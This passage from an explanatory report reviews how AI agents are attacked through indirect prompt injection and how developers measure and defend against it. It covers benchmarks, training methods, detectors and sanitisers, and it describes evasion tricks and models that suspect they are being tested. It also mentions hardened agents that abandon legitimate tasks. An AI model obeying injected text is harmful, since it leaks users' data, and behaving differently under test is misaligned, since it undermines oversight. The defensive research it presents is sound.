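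Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But they argue that a low score doesn't show that a defence is robust, since the most a test can do is fail to break it.

### A benchmark made from public competitions

The injection figure that developers now quote most prominently comes from public contests to break models, run by the security company Gray Swan (2026) for a community it puts at more than 23,000 attackers. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers to turn the results into a benchmark of indirect injections. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes the competition.

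According to the Fable 5.1 card, the benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacker tries to make the agent do something that can't be undone, such as stealing or deleting data or making a payment. Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models.

Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models later score worse than ones that weren't in the contest. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic now reports only models that the contestants didn't target. As a result, every model in the chart faces only attacks written for other models. A low score shows that those attacks don't carry over to the model, but it doesn't show how the model would fare if the next contest targeted it.

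### Scores for current models

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July results. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, and 2.0% of attackers succeeded when they had 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another developer, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

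By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, and Opus 5's score had more than doubled, although the September run also counted answers from a fallback model. The table also shows results from tests in which the attacker was trained on the same scenarios it would face. None of the September tests used Anthropic's filters against injection, which it calls probes.

| Model | Test | Per attempt | With repeated attempts |
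|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, September | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, September | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, older trained attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, older trained attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
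| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, stronger trained attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger trained attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but much less safe against the stronger one. Both tests used the same 40 scenarios, and the only difference was that Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive stress test, since a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the target's exact tasks or make 200 attempts unnoticed. It has still chosen the stronger attacker for its main coding test from now on.

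The Fable 5.1 rows partly measure the older Opus 4.8, because a safety classifier passes that model any request it flags as possible hacking. With the older attacker, this happened to 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so the 9.26% is very nearly a score for Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker it happened to about 64%, and every successful attack was among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack, but this doesn't show that the model is immune, since the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. The combined score is the relevant one for a company buying the product, because it gets the classifier and both models.

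Results also vary with the way an agent works. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted all attacks in one coding test, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical setting, where the agent reads a screen and clicks, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Fable 5.1 did far better in Anthropic's September graphical test, where 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, but graphical tasks were still its weakest area on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of graphical cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none where the agent only called tools. The last figure is the most relevant to the office assistant, which works through tools, unless it is later given a browser.

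Safeguards can greatly reduce attackers' success. With the probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 in coding fell from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, though it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. In a browser test of 110 scenarios, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded with a mode that also checks the agent's actions. However, Anthropic had prepared these attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the newer models, so nobody had adapted them to that mode. An earlier browser result, zero successes in 129 scenarios, was behind the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

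Even if a test correctly records no successful attacks in $n$ independent scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level, or 2.7% for 110 scenarios. This bound applies only to further scenarios and attacks of the same sort.

Newer models have appeared since the September card. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with 2.3% and 2.5% of attackers succeeding within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. For Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the figure was 94.3%. Gray Swan sells testing to the laboratories whose models it ranks, but it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the underlying results. It also developed 12 of the tracker's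 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on this benchmark, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the result in Nvidia's favour.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own October figures of 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol. The second figure implies that 2.87% of the indirect attacks worked. That rate isn't comparable to Gemini's 2.3%, which attackers achieved with 15 attempts and on different scenarios.

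Fable 5.1's scores don't fully carry over to its successor, Fable 5.2, either. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still hands suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but that its classifier blocks about 60% fewer of them, so the new model will answer more of them itself. The new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and that doubt applies to injection tests as much as to any other test.

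### Fifteen attempts at 0.2%

A reader who knows only the rate for one attempt, $p$, might work out the rate for $k$ attempts by treating them as independent, like rolls of a die. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For Opus 5's July score this gives $1-0.998^{15}$, or about 3.0%. The reported figure was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

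The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt against this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% and 99%, so the gap between expected and measured rates was wider after a hundred attempts than after ten.

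The formula fails because scenarios differ. Some jobs are easy to hijack and others very hard, and an attacker who has failed 14 times is probably facing a hard one. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the average over all $n$ scenarios is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

which can't exceed the simple formula with the average rate put in, and falls below it whenever the $p_i$ differ and $k$ is more than 1. Suppose 4% of scenarios give way to one attempt in twenty, and the rest never do. The rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%, and the rate within 15 is 2.1%, close to what Gray Swan measured for Opus 5. Other mixtures would fit about as well.

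These mixtures have different consequences for a defender. If every job carried the same 0.2% risk, an attacker with a thousand independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. In the 4% example, the attacker could never hijack jobs outside that 4%, and the company could remove most of the danger by finding the few exposed jobs and restricting them. The company can't tell from the average which situation it is in, so it needs the results for each scenario.

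Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that favours the attacker. On the benchmark, each attempt is a text from a fixed list, so none builds on earlier failures. A person who sees the assistant partly comply with a request will write a better one next time, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Outcomes are similarly not independent when a criminal sends one email to a thousand companies that run the same assistant. A success rate of 0.2% suggests two victims, but an email that works on one copy will probably work on many, and most emails will work on none.

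A fixed set of attacks therefore gives the company only a lower limit on what an attacker could do, and that limit may be far too low, as Opus 5's jump from 2.68% to 90.93% shows. For a better estimate for its own assistant, the company would have to pay capable people to attack it for some days. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling these testers exactly which defences are in place. The company can then put the attacks that work into a fixed set and rerun it after every change of model, prompt or tool. A fixed set suits this job because an old attack that starts working again is a fault, whatever newer attacks can do.

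## Hardening the model

When the office assistant reads the supplier's email, the model can either finish the summary or search for the price list. A developer can influence which it does by training it on similar situations. Most companies buy a model that somebody else has trained, so they can't do this themselves. They still benefit from knowing how the developer trained it, because the method affects which attacks still get through.

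### The instruction hierarchy

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models were treating every instruction as if it had the highest privilege. They compared this to running every program in kernel mode, the unrestricted mode that an operating system reserves for itself. They proposed training models to follow the order of authority that role tags are meant to set, so that the model obeys the more privileged source whenever two instructions conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), they trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, using both examples of correct answers and human feedback.

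OpenAI later added a level for the application's developer, between the system and the user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a set of training tasks from OpenAI, defines exactly how a model should apply this order. The model starts with every possible response and considers the instructions from highest priority to lowest. If any remaining responses satisfy an instruction, the model keeps only those. Otherwise, it ignores the instruction. A developer's ban on revealing a PIN therefore overrides a user's request for it, but the model still follows a user's request to answer in French.

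This rule applies only when instructions conflict, which leaves a gap in the office assistant's case. If neither the developer nor the employee has mentioned price lists, the supplier's request doesn't conflict with any instruction, and the rule taken literally would allow it. The developer can narrow the gap by writing in the system prompt that the assistant must never send files because an email asks for them.

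Guo and colleagues wanted a model to fail their tasks only when it mishandled conflicting instructions, so they kept the tasks easy, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. A short program checks each answer. An attacker model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model being trained, and keeps revising the message until its attempts run out. The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and training makes the answers that pass more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as repeating a password that the prompt says is not confidential, and refusing them counts as a failure.

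Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections against agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model on the training tasks and let them revise their attempts. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. A newly trained automated attacker also made steady progress against the trained model, so the model wasn't immune despite its perfect score on fixed injections.

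### Structured queries and preference training

A separate line of academic work, by Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and colleagues, began with StruQ, short for "structured queries". StruQ puts the user's instructions and outside text in separate parts of the prompt. The researchers plant an instruction in the outside text and train the model to answer as if that instruction were absent. The separation resembles that of a parameterised query, except that the model only learns a tendency to respect it.

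SecAlign, their next method, also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. Each training example pairs a good answer, which does what the user asked, with a bad one, which obeys the planted instruction. Meta-SecAlign, a later version developed with Meta, uses the same kind of pair. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, give its training objective, in slightly different notation, as

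$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid p)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid p)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid p)}$$

Here $p$ is a prompt containing an injection, $y^+$ is the good answer and $y^-$ is the bad one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ gives it under the original model. The first term of $\Delta$ measures how much more likely the good answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the bad answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to $\Delta$. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which means increasing $\Delta$.

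At the start of training, the probabilities have not changed, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, $\Delta$ becomes $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to about 0.22.

Peng and colleagues point out that this objective judges each answer as a whole. A hijacked model often carries out both the user's task and the injected one, for example by writing a good summary and then obeying the supplier, and such an answer fits neither half of the pair. Their method, SecOPD, scores every token instead. The model answers a prompt that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model computes how likely each token of that answer would have been without the injection. Training encourages the tokens to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the model did, and discourages those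 to which it assigns a lower one.

The SecOPD paper tested Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD on the same 27-billion-parameter model, training a new attacker against each version and allowing ten tries per example. The attacker succeeded on 97.9% of examples with no defence, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. Chen and Wagner worked on both methods, so the poor result for Meta-SecAlign doesn't come from a rival team. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the two methods looked almost equal, at 5.5% and 4.7%. The 9.0% comes from a test of text answers, where the attacker might only want an extra sentence added, so it isn't an estimate of how often an agent would send out a file.

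### Marking the source of each token

An attacker can imitate a trusted speaker's style and sometimes the role tags too, so some researchers try to mark the source of text inside the network. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Guo and colleagues mention a 2024 method that adds a learned set of numbers for the speaker's role to every token's embedding. ASIDE, a 2025 design by Egor Zverev and colleagues, instead rotates the embeddings of outside text, so the same word has a different embedding in an instruction than in an email. Rotation preserves the distances between embeddings, so the words in the email keep their relations to one another.

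The supplier controls the words of the email but not this mark, which the software adds, and that is an advantage over tags made of text. But the model still has to learn what the mark means and act on it, and nothing guarantees that it will. A company that rents a model over the internet can't change how that model represents tokens, so it must rely on the model's developer to adopt the method.

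### Training against an automated attacker

Hand-written injections soon become too easy for a model in training. Developers now use adversarial training, in which they train a second model to find new injections and then train the agent on the ones that succeed.

In December 2025, OpenAI used an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses in the Atlas browser's agent. The attacker had access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, and this gave it an advantage over criminals. It found attacks that unfolded over tens or even hundreds of steps, some using strategies that human testers hadn't reported. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the successful attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

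OpenAI's post is useful for understanding the method, but it gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell from it how much the method achieved. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. The researchers first wrote varied conversations in which an agent used tools and handled invented private information. Automated attackers then produced thousands of injections that worked in those conversations. To get a safe answer to each injection, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept the answers in which the model ignored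 the injection and did what the user had asked. They then removed the warning from the prompts and trained Gemini 2.5 on these answers. They also used reinforcement learning.

A set of old attacks that had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then adapted their attacks to the new model. The strongest attack, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection, made Gemini 2.5 misuse its email tool 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8%. With the calendar tool, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%.

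The success rate of a different attack, which builds injections from random-looking tokens, fell from 98.6% to zero on the same calendar tool. The training had carried over to a new tool, but it worked much better against gibberish than against plausible language, which is what a supplier would send. These tests used the model alone, without the other safeguards Google adds in its products.

### Why a larger collection can give a weaker defence

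If developers train a model on the attacks they find, a tool that finds more attacks should make the model safer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this by running two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, and saving every injection that worked. Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

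The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of correct behaviour. They tested the trained models on 40 other tasks, using three attacks not used in training. Two of these attacks could keep rewriting an injection for about 250 tries per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best, with the number of hijacked tasks in brackets. The last column covers a third tool, which He and colleagues built themselves.

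| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. He et al. think this is partly because the tools keep reusing a trick once it works. Both tools have a feature meant to encourage variety, but it rewards differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

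Suppose a developer trains the office assistant on a thousand malicious emails that all claim the employee's request is already finished. The assistant learns to ignore that claim in any wording, but it learns little about an email that disguises the attacker's instruction as an item on the employee's to-do list. Adding one example of that disguise might help more than adding another thousand emails that make the original claim.

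To measure the variety of attacks, the researchers had a language model describe the trick behind each successful injection and combined these descriptions into a list of basic techniques. Another model then scored how fully the list explained attacks from outside the collection, from 0 to 1. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool, gets an extra reward when a working attack uses a technique that isn't on its list yet. Its score reached about 0.60, and the models trained on its attacks were the hardest to hijack in every set-up.

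The experiment was very small. In three of the four comparisons between RL-Hammer and PISmith, the difference was only one or two tasks. On Llama the two collections were nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 injections), so those results provide little evidence about the effect of a larger collection. The remaining difference, 11 versus 19 tasks on Qwen, is close to what chance could produce. The tasks were also unusually hard. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the researchers picked these 40 because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

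PIPETTE's success doesn't settle the question either, because its collection was both the largest and the most varied of the three. A cleaner test would compare collections of equal size. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differed in size and that nobody has checked the model's judgements of variety against human ones. Still, earlier research on chatbot jailbreaks also found that varied training attacks protect better against new ones. The experiment shows that a large number of training attacks doesn't guarantee safety, but not how much variety helps.

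### Training both sides in turn

PIPETTE collects attacks once and then trains the agent once. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, September 2026) alternates the two steps for ten rounds, so the attacker always works against the latest version of the agent. The attacker gets more credit for injections that take effect several steps after the agent reads them.

The researchers noticed that most test injections are immediate orders to do something unrelated to the task. They rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks so that the harmful action came later, as part of a plausible piece of work, but kept the attacker's goals the same. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%. The supplier's email about deliveries is this kind of attack, and a model trained on blunt orders may not resist it.

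When the attacks stayed fixed during training, the agent learned to resist nearly all of them within three rounds and then had little left to learn. It was later hijacked in 9.7% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 4.2% for the agent trained against an attacker that kept changing. CoDeL therefore supports He and colleagues' explanation and suggests that developers need to keep looking for new attacks after each round of training. Both test models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit may differ for a large commercial model.

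### Refused and abandoned work

Training a model to be suspicious can make it worse at its job. The model can refuse a chat jailbreak because the user has asked for something harmful. But when the attack is an indirect injection, such as a malicious paragraph in an email, the user's request is legitimate, so the model has to ignore that paragraph and still use the rest of the email.

He and colleagues found that standard training often damages this ability. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without an attack before training, but only 15.5% after learning by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks. A likely reason is that the model had learned to stop whenever the data contained anything phrased as a command, as many harmless emails do. Reinforcement learning preserved more of its ability. However, the usual scoring gives zero both to an agent that obeys the attacker and to one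 that ignores the attacker but gives up on the task, so it doesn't distinguish between two failures that need different corrections.

Developers can reduce this side effect by rewarding the right behaviour more precisely. The full PIPETTE method trains the agent to check whether outside text is meant to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The method also scores individual tokens. After this training, Llama-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. CoDeL gives the agent separate rewards for resisting the attack and for making progress on the task. When Yang and colleagues removed the second reward, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%, and attacks succeeded more often.

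Hardening can also weaken a model outside security tests. GPT-5-Mini's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 71% of comparisons before hierarchy training and 66% afterwards. When Guo and colleagues left out the training tasks that penalize needless refusal, GPT-5-Mini's average helpfulness score on sensitive requests dropped from 0.77 to 0.61. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public chatbot ranking after adversarial training, and Shi and colleagues say that such training, done carefully, need not noticeably weaken a model.

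### Whether better models will be enough

Peng and colleagues say their result challenges the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. They used the same 19,000 simple training examples as Meta-SecAlign, but the attacker's success rate was 9.0% against their model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. That suggests the earlier weakness came partly from poor training methods and that better ones could bring further gains. The PIPETTE results support this. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had already been trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, yet the strongest search hijacked it in 92.5% of the 40 hard tasks. After PIPETTE's training, that fell to 10%.

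Making models more capable hasn't had the same effect. Google ran its attacks on successive versions of Gemini from early 2024, and robustness didn't improve nearly as much as general ability. Some versions that followed instructions better were easier to hijack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. Shi and colleagues consider training necessary but insufficient, because it protects against known attacks but nobody can quantify its protection against unknown ones.

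Defences also tend to score worse when another team chooses the test. In tests by He et al., the strongest search hijacked SecOPD in 30% of the hard tasks, compared with 5% for PIPETTE on the same underlying model. In tests by Yang et al., a smaller model completed 27% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with SecOPD, down from 63% with no defence. The tests differ too much to rank the methods, and each team had an interest in its own method. But they suggest treating a success rate from the paper that introduces a defence as the best case.

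So far, the evidence better supports the view that training can only lower the odds of a successful attack. Peng and colleagues expect that future attacks may break their model. The optimistic view would have better support if several successive models held out against new attackers who used unfamiliar techniques and had plenty of time to practise. Lower odds are still useful, and might be enough for an assistant that only summarises public web pages, but not for one that can send out all of a company's contracts.

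This training also doesn't cover some attacks, such as forged sender addresses, which contain no instruction for the model to ignore. Peng and colleagues say that SecOPD doesn't address malicious users either, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy.

### Questions for a vendor

A buyer should ask how the application labels the text it gives the model. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a model trained on the hierarchy gives more influence to text with a privileged label, so a labelling mistake becomes a security flaw. If the office assistant's software copies saved notes into the system prompt, a sentence saved from a supplier's email gains the developer's authority. Training the model to follow the hierarchy more closely could then make the attack more effective. The application's vendor has to fix this, even if another company trained the model.

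The model's developer should be able to say which attack techniques it used in training and which it held back for testing. A number such as "thousands of attacks" is a poor answer, because they could all be versions of one trick. The buyer should also ask whether attackers adapted their attacks to the version now on sale. Testing Google's model with only the old attacks would have given a reassuring figure of 18%.

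When the developer quotes an attack success rate, they should also report the model's utility under attack, measured on the same version and in the same test.

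## Marking and filtering outside text

A company that buys its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it runs the software that fetches the supplier's email and adds it to the context. That software can mark the email as outside text, scan it for injections, delete parts of it, or check whether the email has changed what the assistant is about to do. Developers of these defences often report that almost no attacks get through, but far more tend to succeed once an attacker adapts to the defence. Some filters also block so much harmless text that the assistant can hardly work.

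### Marking

Microsoft calls its marking method spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode. In each version, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

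The researchers tested OpenAI models from 2023 on 1,000 invented documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When asked to summarize the documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instruction 50–60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, delimiting halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo performed ordinary tasks much worse on encoded text, and only GPT-4 handled it well.

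An attacker who learns the delimiter can type it too, so Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting. They suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, an attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it, which is about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

A random marker is hard for an attacker to imitate, but the model still has to heed it. When Google tested spotlighting on Gemini, Shi and colleagues found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, it may do less against a polite request that contains no such phrases. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested delimiting on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. It lowered attack success only from 57.7% to 41.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.0% to 71.7%. Repeating the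 user's request after the outside text lowered attack success to 27.8% with no loss of utility. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues defeated both methods.

### Detectors

A detector is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

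Detectors do very well on text that resembles their training examples. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a detector with an F1 score above 0.98. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect. The same detector flagged about a third of the harmless texts on security topics taken from public collections. None of the three detectors Shire and Kim trained could keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of those texts, at any threshold. Training on harmless texts that look like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on test examples built the same way, but not on the public texts. Shire and Kim chose the texts to provoke false alarms, so an ordinary inbox should produce fewer.

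One cause is that detectors react to particular words. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that the word "ignore" alone could cause a detector to flag a harmless sentence as an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on five detectors. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each one flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-like words | The same prompts without those words |
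|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the words drive the false alarms. That fits the results for Protect AI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, but the other three detectors still flagged 48–87% of the prompts without the words, so they must also react to something else. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. If the attacks in the training data come from one collection and the harmless texts from another, a detector can score well just by telling the collections apart.

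*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well detectors separate indirect injections from harmless text. It measured the chance that a detector would give a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text, so guessing would get 0.5. Two small detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI v2, got 0.62 and 0.42, the second worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model asked whether each text contained an injection, got 0.909. But a model that follows instructions can also follow the attacker's. When the attacks included extra text aimed at Qwen, the two small detectors each caught over 100 more of them, because the extra text was full of commands. Running both kinds of detector therefore makes some sense, although this produces false alarms from both.

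Newer guard models may be less sensitive to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found false alarm rates between zero and about 11% on harmless prompts containing these words. A buyer also needs to know what share of attacks a guard catches, because a guard that never raised an alarm would have a false alarm rate of zero.

False alarms do the most damage when each one stops the whole task. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless texts, independently of one another, a task that needs $m$ texts avoids a false alarm with probability $(1-f)^m$. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a summary of twelve harmless emails would succeed only 54% of the time. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a blocking detector in front of a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 69% to 7%.

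### Deleting the instruction

A sanitiser removes the suspicious passage and lets the agent carry on with the rest. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model for this. The model checks each tool result for an injection and copies out any it finds. Ordinary software then finds the copied text in the tool result, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.

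Researchers tested PromptArmor on an agent running GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with four of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Without a defence, at least one of the four worked in 54.5% of cases. With a second copy of GPT-4.1 as the sanitiser, none worked, and the sanitiser wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results. The same model could therefore recognise injections it would otherwise have followed. Weaker models did worse as sanitisers. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the attacks, which fell to 16% when the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest Qwen3 model wrongly flagged 63% of clean results when it answered without reasoning, and missed 76% of attacks when allowed to reason first.

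The sanitising model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to hijack it too. To avoid this, Das and colleagues trained CommandSans, a small model that can label words but can't follow instructions. It predicts whether each token belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system, and the software deletes the tokens it flags. If an email asks its recipient to post a form and tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward bank statements, the software deletes only the second request. They trained the basic version on about 4,000 texts labelled by GPT-4, none of which contained attacks.

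A later version of CommandSans, whose training included synthetic attacks, reduced attack success in AgentDojo from 34.7% to 3.5% on GPT-4o (2024), from 5.0% to 0.7% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and from 16.0% to 0.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Ordinary task completion rose by 8 points on GPT-4o and fell by 4–5 points on the other two. Das and colleagues invited experts to attack the basic version on a small email agent. The experts, who had its source code and could see which passages it deleted, succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% without the defence. Most of the successful attacks put punctuation inside words, which the later version could handle. One presented the order as a third party's compliance rules, and CommandSans still has no good defence against that.

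A sanitiser that deletes only text addressed to an AI can also miss attacks. The EchoLeak email was addressed to the employee and never mentioned AI, so the sanitiser probably wouldn't delete it. It would also have nothing to delete in a forged sender's address, which contains no instruction. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that formal wording, such as "shall" in a contract, might cause false alarms, but it hasn't tested this.

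### Running the agent without the user's request

If the assistant would make the same tool call whatever the employee had asked for, the idea for it probably came from the email. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a defence on this observation. Before the software executes the agent's tool calls, it runs the model again on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it. An embedding model converts a description of each call into a list of numbers, $\phi$. The software stops the agent if any call $c$ that it proposes is close enough to any call $h$ from the reruns so far:

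$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8$$

The left side equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. In the attack on the price list, the rerun would also produce a call to send mail to the address the supplier chose, so the calls would match and the software would stop the agent before it sent the mail. If the employee had asked the agent to reply to a client, nothing in the rerun would prompt the agent to send that reply.

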